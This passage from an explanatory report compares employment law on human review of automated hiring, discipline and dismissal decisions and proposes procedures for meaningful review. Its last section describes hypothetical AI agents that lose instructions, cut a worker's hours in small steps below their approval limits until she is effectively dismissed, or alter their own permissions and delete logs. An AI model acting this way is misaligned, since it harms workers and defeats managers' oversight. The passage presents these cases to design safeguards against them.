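The change also shows in publicity from the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney. His office promised "independent verification" in *CA Senate Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026), but by the end of August it promised only "human oversight and verification" in *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026). Engadget's headline that the law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers is too broad, because an employer may still rely mainly on AI if a person corroborates the result.

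The final law might not cover one of the lawmakers' own examples. The Senate committee's analysis describes the case of a Mr Diallo, whose entry pass stopped working. Over the following days he lost access to the company's computer systems, and security staff escorted him from the building. His manager could do nothing. Three weeks later the company found out that his previous manager, who had been laid off, had not renewed Diallo's contract in a new computer system. Diallo got his job back but lost three weeks' pay, and his colleagues became distant. He eventually left.

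SB 947 covers software derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence that produces a simplified output, such as a score or a recommendation. A program that locks people out when a contract date passes probably doesn't fit that definition. Someone in the EU who lost a job this way could at least argue that Article 22 applied, because it covers decisions made by fixed rules as well as by AI.

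### Proof and penalties in California

The strongest part of SB 947 may be its rule on proof. Once the Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor shows that software was used in the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the software or that it followed the rules. By contrast, the workers suing Meta over its layoffs have to prove the software's role.

The clause shifts the burden once there is proof that software made "a disciplinary or deactivation decision", although the rest of the law is about discipline and termination. "Deactivation" seems to be left over from the drafts that covered gig workers. An employer could argue that the shift does not apply to dismissals, but a court would probably reject that argument because the same sentence also mentions termination decisions.

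The civil penalty is 500 dollars per violation. If a reviewer costs 40 dollars an hour and needs half an hour for a case, skipping the review saves 20 dollars. An employer that considered only this penalty would save money on average by skipping the review if the chance of having to pay were below 4 per cent. A lawsuit by the commissioner or a prosecutor could cost much more, because they can also seek punitive damages and legal fees. The employee can't sue under the act herself, so its deterrent effect depends largely on how many cases these officials take up. She can complain to the commissioner, and the employer may not retaliate against her for it.

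The act has two main exemptions. A union can waive it in a collective agreement, but only if the agreement does so explicitly and provides protection from algorithmic management. The act also doesn't apply where federal rules or contracts for aircraft development or defence require the software or make it reasonably necessary.

### Oversight under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers far more personnel decisions than SB 947 but requires less human work on each one. It treats AI as high-risk when employers use it to target job advertisements, filter applications, evaluate candidates, monitor performance, decide on promotion or dismissal, or allocate tasks based on a worker's behaviour or personal traits. A tool that only performs a narrow procedural task, such as converting résumés to one format, can be exempt from these rules unless it profiles people.

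The developer must design a high-risk system so that people can understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much, and override or stop it. The employer must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. The employer must also tell workers and their representatives before introducing the system, and tell applicants that it helps to decide about them. Someone seriously harmed by a decision can ask for an explanation of the part the AI played.

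These rules do not require a person to review each case. An employer could assign a qualified overseer, monitor the overall results and still let the software reject an individual applicant, as long as Article 22 of the GDPR allowed it. The GDPR limits what software may decide alone, while the AI Act regulates the quality of the system and its supervision.

These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU adopted a delay on 29 June. Parliament and the Council had both settled on 2 December 2027 as the new date for employment systems by the time talks began, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus On AI* (2026). From that date, employers that break the rules will risk fines of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

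Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI that infers people's emotions at work from biometric data such as faces and voices, except for medical or safety reasons. Human review does not lift the ban, so an interview tool that scores an applicant's nervousness from her voice is illegal even if a recruiter examines every score. Fines can reach 35 million euros or 7 per cent of turnover. The ban does not cover software that looks for anger in written messages, because it does not use biometric data.

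From 1 January 2027, a similar California law, AB 1883, will prohibit employers from using AI-powered surveillance tools to infer someone's emotional state or collect data from an employee's nervous system. The scope of its safety exception is still an important question for employers, according to the National Law Review (2026).

### Notices, opt-outs and audits in the United States

California's privacy rules on automated decisions cover some of what SB 947 leaves out. From 1 January 2027, businesses subject to the state's privacy law, mostly larger ones, must follow these rules when technology fully or largely replaces human judgment in significant decisions. The rules apply to hiring, pay, work assignments, promotion and termination, for contractors as well as employees.

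To avoid these duties, a business needs a person who understands the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. This is a stricter test of human involvement than corroboration under SB 947. A business that fails the test can still use the software, but it has to notify people beforehand, explain the decision on request and usually let them opt out. It can refuse an opt-out if it offers an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. It can also refuse one for some hiring and work-allocation tools that work as intended and do not unlawfully discriminate.

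From January 2027, California will also require employers to disclose details when AI or other automation replaces jobs and causes a mass layoff. Under SB 951, the employer's legally required layoff notice must state which functions it is automating and what technology it is using, National Law Review reports. The law doesn't require anyone to disclose that software chose whom to lay off.

Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024 that provided for appeals to a person. The state postponed it and then, in May 2026, replaced it with a narrower law on automated decisions, due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The new law, which only the state's attorney general can enforce, keeps a qualified right to human review after an adverse decision.

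Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that discriminates against protected groups in hiring, promotion, discipline or discharge. Employers must also tell people when they use AI for these purposes, and they can't use ZIP codes as a stand-in for a protected characteristic. The law doesn't require a person to review any decision.

New York City's Local Law 144 covers automated tools for hiring and promotion, but not for dismissal. Since July 2023 employers using these tools have needed an independent bias audit no more than a year old, a public summary of the results and advance notice to candidates. Fines start at 500 dollars and rise to 1,500 dollars for later violations. The law applies only when a tool largely replaces human discretion, so an employer that decides its recruiters have the final say can conclude that it needs no audit.

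US federal law gives workers no general right to have a person make employment decisions about them. Laws against discrimination apply whether a manager or a program decides, and *Mobley v. Workday* tests how far they apply to a software vendor. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission removed its guidance on AI in January 2025. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but a lawsuit could delay one or lead a court to block it.

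### Objections from employers and unions

SB 947 follows a broader bill, SB 7, which would have covered hiring and nearly all other employment decisions. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 7 in October 2025. In his veto message, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduces, Newsom shared the concern about harm to workers but objected to "unfocused notification requirements" that applied even to harmless tools. He also thought employers should be able to use customer ratings to reward good staff. SB 947 does not require notice before a tool is used. Its March draft still restricted the use of customer ratings, but a later version removed that restriction.

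The California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups still opposed the June draft. They argued that it regulated low-risk uses, imposed heavy compliance costs and exposed even the smallest employers to expensive lawsuits. They also feared it would discourage the development of tools that could reduce bias.

The objection that the bill was too broad was reasonable against SB 7, which would have required notices about many harmless tools, but it is much weaker against the final SB 947. Half an hour of a reviewer's time costs 20 dollars in the example above, which is little compared with the income that a wrongly dismissed employee loses. Employers have a better argument when they object to the uncertainty, because they must work out what "primarily" means and could end up in court if they guess wrong. Cost is also a more serious objection to human review in hiring, where one vacancy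 can attract 1,000 applications.

The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored the bill, and its coalition supported the June draft because it required independent corroboration, covered deactivations, and protected workers from punishment for things that software only predicted they would do. The final law contains none of these protections in full. An employer may still dismiss an employee because a program predicts she will perform badly next year, if a person corroborates the prediction and no other law forbids the dismissal.

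The narrower ban that survived addresses one of the unions' main worries. The committee describes a product with a "Union Vulnerability Index" that flags groups or locations where staff may organise. From July 2027, an employer in California may not use such a system to predict that someone will exercise a legal right and then act against that person for it. The EU's platform directive goes further and bans platforms from predicting whether workers will join a union, even if the platforms don't act on the prediction.

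### What a person must do, by decision and place

The table leaves out general employment law, such as the German and French rules on dismissal.

| Jurisdiction | Rejecting an applicant | Disciplining or dismissing an employee | Closing a gig worker's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Decide, unless an Article 22 exception applies; then usually review on request | Decide, unless an Article 22 exception applies; then usually review on request | Decide in every case, once national law includes the directive; until then, as for employees |
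| UK | Review on request, if software decided alone | Review on request, if software decided alone | Review on request, if software decided alone |
| California | Nothing in every case; larger businesses must offer an opt-out or a human appeal, with exceptions, from January 2027 | Corroborate the decision if the employer relied primarily on software, from July 2027 | Nothing in every case; larger businesses must offer an opt-out or a human appeal, from January 2027 |
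| Colorado | Review on request, within limits, from January 2027 | Review on request, within limits, from January 2027 | Depends on whether the law treats the work as employment |
| Illinois (AI amendment) | Nothing; the employer must give notice and avoid discrimination | Nothing; the employer must give notice and avoid discrimination | Nothing |
| New York City (Local Law 144) | Nothing; the employer needs a bias audit and must give notice | Nothing | Nothing |
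| US federal law | Nothing; discrimination law applies | Nothing; discrimination law applies | Nothing; discrimination law mostly protects employees |

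## Which decisions need a person, and what must that person do?

An employer can obey most of these laws and still let wrongful decisions stand, because it seldom has to check whether its reviewers catch mistakes. Unions and employers agree on the principle of human control. At an event held by CESI, a European trade union confederation, participants wanted guarantees of "humans in control over consequential decisions". The employers' group in the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, prefers to enforce existing law but also wants employers to follow a "human in command" principle, according to BIA's *EESC Employers' Group Lodges Counter-Opinion*. Neither phrase helps an HR department decide which decisions are consequential or what the human should do.

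### Five tests

Human review costs money, so it makes sense to start with when it is worth the cost. Suppose a share p of the software's decisions are wrong and a reviewer corrects a share d of those errors. Each error that stands costs the worker an amount L, and each review costs c. If the reviewer rarely spoils a correct decision, a review prevents more harm than it costs when

p × d × L > c

If p is 10 per cent, d is 50 per cent and a wrongful dismissal costs the worker 10,000 euros, each review prevents 500 euros of harm on average. A review that takes two and a half hours, at 40 euros an hour, costs 100 euros. If a faulty rota costs a worker two hours' pay at 15 euros an hour, a review prevents 1.50 euros of harm on average, while five minutes of a manager's time costs about 3.30 euros.

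Employers rarely know p or d, and the formula puts no price on a chance to be heard. Five questions help to fill those gaps:

1. **How much does the person stand to lose?** The answer sets L, and it depends on the person as well as the decision. A worker with savings can survive a month's suspension that would cost another her flat.
2. **Can the employer undo the decision?** Back pay repairs a bonus that was too low, so an appeal afterwards works almost as well as a review beforehand. It does not fully repair a dismissal.
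3. **Would an error come to light unaided?** A worker whose rota is wrong complains the same day, but a good applicant who gets a rejection usually doesn't know that anything went wrong. If errors stay hidden, the employer can't estimate p without an audit.
4. **Does the decision rest on social or contextual judgment?** Software can check whether a certificate has expired much more reliably than whether someone was rude to a customer or had a good reason to be. Here p is probably higher, and a person may have more to contribute.
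5. **Does the worker have facts the system lacks?** If she does, d stays low until somebody asks her, however carefully the reviewer reads the file.

The last question matters even for a system with excellent average results. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decisions, warns that a pattern may hold for most people and still be wrong about an individual. It adds that people with precarious finances or certain disabilities may be less able to challenge a decision. An employer therefore can't assume that the workers with the most to lose will appeal.

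Adding the answers into a total score would be a mistake, because they call for different remedies. An appeal does little about errors that nobody notices, and a worker who can't pay her rent in October gets little help from an audit the following spring.

### Twelve decisions

An employer can let the software decide and add audits or a quick appeal, or it can require a person to review a decision before it takes effect. It can also have a person decide from the start. The software may then supply records or flag a problem, but it doesn't propose an outcome.

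| Decision | Possible loss | Hard to undo? | Errors hidden? | Needs judgment? | Worker has missing facts? | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a required licence | Medium | No, if quick | No | No | Yes | Automation with appeal |
| Ranking applicants to set the reading order | Small | No | Yes | Partly | Sometimes | Automation with audits |
| Rejecting below a cut-off | Medium | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Small pool: review before effect. Large pool: automation with appeal, after an audit |
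| Scoring an interview for social skills | Medium | Partly | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Person from the start |
| Final hiring choice | Large | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Review before effect |
| Shift assignment | Small | No | No | Rarely | Yes | Automation with appeal |
| Individual pay change | Medium | No | Often | Partly | Yes | Review before effect |
| Promotion | Large | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Person from the start |
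| Disciplinary warning | Medium | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Review before effect |
| Urgent suspension for safety | Small, if paid | No | No | Partly | Yes | Automation with appeal, for one working day |
| Layoff selection | Large | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Person from the start |
| Dismissal | Large | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Person from the start |

These are answers for a typical case, and the law sometimes requires more. Audits are cheap enough to add to every row.

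The licence check is the easiest to automate, although a mistake can lose someone a job. In *Fully automated decision making AI systems*, a post for the ICO, Binns and Gallo explain that a reviewer can easily check and correct a simple if-then rule, whereas a machine learning system's errors may be hard to identify in a single case. If the applicant learns that the employer has no valid licence on file for her, she can send a photo of her licence the same afternoon.

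If the recruiter doesn't read the application of everyone on a ranked list, the stricter row for cut-offs applies. For shift assignment, an employer should audit each worker's total hours as well as hear complaints about individual weeks, because small losses of hours add up.

Whether pay decisions need a person is more debatable. A program can apply a published pay scale without human review, because staff can check the result. There is a stronger case for review of an individual rise or cut, because a worker seldom knows what her colleagues received and so can't tell if hers was a mistake. In its December 2025 report, the European Parliament wanted people to make the final decision on pay changes and on renewing or ending contracts, according to Poland Insight's *MEPs Call for EU Rules on Algorithmic Management* (2026).

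Formulas have usually predicted job performance better than experts, and managers who often overruled a hiring test hired people who left sooner. For the final hiring choice, people should therefore score the interviews, a fixed formula should combine the scores, and a manager should review the result and give a written reason if she departs from it. The case for a manager making the choice is stronger in promotion. The formulas' advantage there was much smaller, and the colleague who misses out will keep working for the same manager and can reasonably expect her to explain the choice.

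Software may have to suspend someone within seconds, for instance if a van's sensors suggest that the driver is drunk. It can do so at once if the driver keeps full pay and a person examines the case by the next working day. If nobody has looked by then, the case should go to a senior manager while the pay continues, so that any delay costs the employer and not the driver. Suppose nine alarms in ten are false and a day's pay is 120 euros. The employer then spends 1,200 euros on wages for each drunk driver it stops, which is cheap compared with a crash. (EU platforms will not have this option, because the Platform Work Directive reserves suspensions for a human being.)

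### Rejecting 950 applicants

Mass rejection is the hardest case. The errors are nearly invisible and hard to undo, which favours having a person review rejections before they take effect, but many employers skip that review. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* cites a survey of 1,000 British HR and recruitment professionals in which 37 per cent automated rejections entirely. A background-checking company ran the survey, so the figure is only a rough guide.

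Giving each of the 950 applications three minutes takes 47.5 hours, which at 40 euros an hour costs two euros per applicant. A stronger objection to individual review than cost is that those three minutes may achieve nothing. The ICO describes a manager whose software marks candidates red, amber or green. She has been trained to review every score, but she concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though a person made them.

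The employer could use the same 47.5 hours to have a recruiter spend half an hour on each of 95 applications, picked at random from the 950, with the scores hidden. Suppose 190 of the 950 applicants have a career gap and the software has marked all of them down. The sample should include about 19 of them. If the recruiter finds that four of the 19 are as good as people on the shortlist, the employer has strong evidence of a fault in the software that a glance at each file would probably have missed.

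An audit usually comes too late to help people outside the sample. But the employer can hold all the rejections back for a week while the recruiter works through the 95 files, and few applicants would mind the extra wait. If she finds a fault, the employer corrects the filter and runs all 950 applications through it again, so the other 171 people with career gaps benefit too.

For a large pool, auditing the filter protects applicants better than having a recruiter click through 950 files, but only if the employer is willing to correct the filter. The employer should also tell each rejected applicant which requirement she failed, such as "no forklift licence on file", so that she can dispute it, which she couldn't do with a fit score of 62. The audit can't show who would have done the job well. Finding that out would take trial hires or something similar.

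When the pool is small, a recruiter should read every application rather than a sample. At ten minutes each, 100 applications take about 17 hours. An employer shouldn't reject anyone because of a personality score that changes with the file format, since an audit of files can't make that score reliable. The public seems to make a similar distinction. The ICO's research on public attitudes found that people were generally comfortable with automated CV filtering but wary of online behavioural assessments.

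Having a person check only a sample of the rejections does not make them human decisions in law. Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making*, a law firm's summary of the ICO's draft guidance, explains that spot checks are not enough because they leave some decisions unchecked. The legal limits and safeguards for automated decisions would therefore still apply.

### How to review a case

According to Burges Salmon, the draft guidance requires a trained reviewer who can change the decision before it takes effect. An employer could meet that requirement with a reviewer who reads the score first and then looks for facts to support it. The order of the steps therefore matters. For a possible dismissal, it should be:

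1. **Form a view from the file.** The reviewer reads the records without the score or recommendation and writes down what she would do. Hiding the score achieves little if every file in her queue belongs to a worker the software has flagged, because she can guess the rest. For every 100 flagged workers, the employer could add the files of 25 others.
2. **Check the inputs.** She finds out which data the software used, whether they belong to the right person, whether anything is missing, and whether they mean what the software took them to mean.
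3. **Hear the worker.** She tells the worker what the records show, gives her a few days to prepare, and asks for her account before anyone has settled on an outcome. The worker should be able to bring a colleague or union representative.
4. **Seek evidence the system did not use.** Besides witness interviews, a California Legislature analysis of an earlier version of SB 947 lists supervisors' evaluations and peer reviews. An evaluation doesn't count as separate evidence if the supervisor copied it from the software's rating.
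5. **Decide, with written reasons.** Only now does she open the score. If it differs from her own view, she looks for the cause in the records. Her reasons should still justify the decision if someone deletes every mention of the score.
6. **Record disagreements.** She notes where she and the software differed, whether she changed her mind, and which input was wrong. The note goes to whoever can correct the system.

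The second step can be impossible with bought software. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with an Italian bank on a checklist for recruitment systems built on another company's language model. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, they warn that the vendor may not get enough technical information from the model's developer, which can make it hard for the employer to oversee the system. If a vendor can't say which data went into a score, a reviewer can't check the data, and the employer shouldn't use the score for a decision that needs review.

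All six steps might take two and a half hours, which is the basis for the 100 euros in the first example. That is about 4 per cent of a month's pay for a full-time worker on 15 euros an hour. A written warning needs less work, but the reviewer should still read the file, check the inputs and call the worker.

### Fourteen absences

The National Law Review uses an attendance example to explain how review should work under SB 947. Software checks timecards and flags an employee as chronically absent. A reviewer reads her file and finds that she is on protected leave, which is time off that the law forbids employers to punish, so the employer can't use the flag against her.

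Suppose the call centre's software reports 14 absences in 60 working days for one employee, and the limit is six. The reviewer first sees only that employee's timecards, mixed in with those of other staff. She notices that most of the absences fall on Mondays and Thursdays, and writes that she would ask why before doing anything else.

When the reviewer checks the inputs, she learns that the software counts every day without a clock-in as an absence. The firm records approved leave in a different system, which the software can't read, and that system shows leave on 11 of the 14 days. The reviewer needs only the dates, so HR doesn't have to tell her that the employee was taking her son to hospital.

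The employee explains the other three days. On one she was at a training course in another office, and on two she was ill and had phoned her supervisor. Her signature is on the other office's attendance sheet, and the supervisor remembers the calls. That leaves two absences, well below the limit. The reviewer issues no warning and records that the software has no access to records of approved leave. HR then checks the other 40 people on the list and finds nine more who were on leave.

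A manager in a hurry would have counted 14 missing days on the timecards and approved the warning. The records and her count would have been correct, but the software had wrongly treated a missing clock-in as a missed shift, and counting the days would not have revealed that. The employee would have received a warning for taking leave she was entitled to, and she might have lost her job after the next one. The nine colleagues would still be on the list, and the firm would have added one more case to its statistics in which a person agreed with the software.

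### Who watches the system

If the reviewer in this example had not passed on what she saw, the fault that affected ten people would not have been found. Gaube and colleagues illustrate how to divide such work with an imaginary employer that uses software to score recorded job interviews. The software transcribes the answers and uses a model trained on 1,000 earlier applicants to rate each applicant's fit from 0 to 100 per cent. The main risk is that a bad transcript lowers someone's score.

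A hiring manager checks individual cases. A tool warns her when the sound is bad or the word error rate is high. This rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. If the transcript is too poor, she ignores the score and assesses the applicant herself. A technician watches for shifts in the scores of different groups, and a compliance officer judges whether reported problems are unfair. The technician and the compliance officer can each stop the software, and all three people report problems to one another.

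The warning tool may be less reliable than it sounds. Calculating a word error rate requires a correct transcript, which the tool doesn't have, so it has to estimate the rate, and the estimate may be worse for some accents. The manager could check the estimate by listening to one minute of an interview while reading the transcript. If about 30 of 150 words are wrong, the error rate is about 20 per cent.

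In their hiring example, Gaube and colleagues found a risk that two official overseers would each leave a problem to the other. All three people in the example also intervene at their own discretion. An employer could reduce the risk by naming one person who must stop the software when it passes a set limit, such as a word error rate for one group that is twice another's. The example is a planning exercise, and nobody has yet shown that this division of work catches more errors.

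### Measuring whether review is real

| Measure | Sign of trouble | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Close to zero, although audits find many wrong flags | An accurate system also leads to few overrides, and a reviewer can meet a target by overruling at random |
| Time per case | Less time than it takes to read the file | A file can be open while the reviewer is at lunch |
| Planted errors caught | The reviewer misses most of them | Invented cases may be easier to spot than real ones, and rarely test whether she would call a witness |
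| Changes of mind after seeing the score | Nearly all towards the score | The score may be right, or she may have kept her first view vague |
| Use of outside evidence | She rarely contacts the worker or anyone else | A one-minute call looks the same in the log as a proper hearing |
| Reversals on appeal | Frequent | Few workers appeal, and the person hearing the appeal may defer to the reviewer |

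Review times are more useful when compared with the time needed to read the file. At 250 words a minute, a 1,500-word file takes about six minutes to read, so a reviewer who approves it in two can't have read it all. A longer review time is only weak evidence that the reviewer did.

Override rates are more informative if the employer assigns cases to reviewers at random. Suppose two reviewers each receive 200 cases, and one overrules the software four times and the other 40 times. Because the cases were assigned at random, both sets should contain about the same number of wrong flags, so the reviewers must have made at least about 36 mistakes between them. The rates don't show who made them, so someone has to investigate a sample of both reviewers' cases from scratch.

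Planted errors are probably the best routine measure, because the employer knows the right answer. They work best alongside a few thorough investigations of real cases, which are harder to game. Employers also need to check results for whole groups. In recruitment, the ICO expects regular testing and monthly bias reviews, according to Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment*.

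None of this will help much if the employer rewards speed. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can encourage people to accept AI outputs quickly instead of questioning them. A reviewer with a quota of 30 cases an hour has two minutes for each. If she misses the errors planted to test her, the employer should change the quota before blaming her.

### What an AI agent should be unable to do alone

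An agent that manages staff needs limits that don't depend on its memory or reasoning. An instruction such as "never dismiss anyone without approval" could disappear from its memory, as Luna's rules on lateness did. It is safer to put the limit in the payroll or personnel system, which would not end a contract until a named manager had logged in and approved the dismissal.

The ICO set out its current expectations for agents in October 2026. According to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026), it wants an agent's level of autonomy to be a "deliberate" choice, with permissions and approval thresholds that match the risk. Emerging methods include human approval for high-risk actions and least-privilege access, which limits an agent to the data and tools its task requires. The ICO also suggests registering each agent with an owner, a set purpose and permissions. These expectations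 appear in a call for evidence, and the ICO plans to publish guidance in spring 2027, according to Malcolm's *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* (2026).

Based on the five tests, an agent with managerial duties should be unable to do any of the following without a person's approval:

- dismiss a worker, select her for layoff, close her account or let her contract lapse;
- issue a warning, or tell a worker or her colleagues that she is under investigation;
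- change an individual's pay, or suspend her beyond one paid working day;
- make a job offer, refuse a promotion, or send out rejections before the audit is complete;
- open medical records or the reasons for someone's leave;
- change its own permissions, rewrite the rules it applies to staff, or delete its logs.

Approval by a second AI agent shouldn't count as human review. An agent can still collect timecards, book meetings, draft letters, publish a rota within agreed limits and remind a manager that a case is waiting, but its drafts need checking against the records. Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI* reports that the regulator warned that language models may still make things up and said that the accuracy required depends on the risk of harm. A warning letter needs closer checking than a meeting reminder because an invented absence could lead to someone losing her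 job.

The limits also have to cover the combined effect of small steps. Suppose an agent may cut a worker's weekly hours by up to 10 per cent without approval. It cuts two hours from a worker's 30-hour week, then another two in each of the next four weeks. Every cut is below the limit, but after five weeks her weekly pay has fallen by a third. If the agent keeps going, it can in effect dismiss her without sending a dismissal letter. The personnel system should therefore add up the changes over several months and stop the agent when the total passes the limit. It should also cap how many people an agent can affect in a day, because a faulty agent could otherwise cut the hours of a whole call centre before a manager arrives for work.
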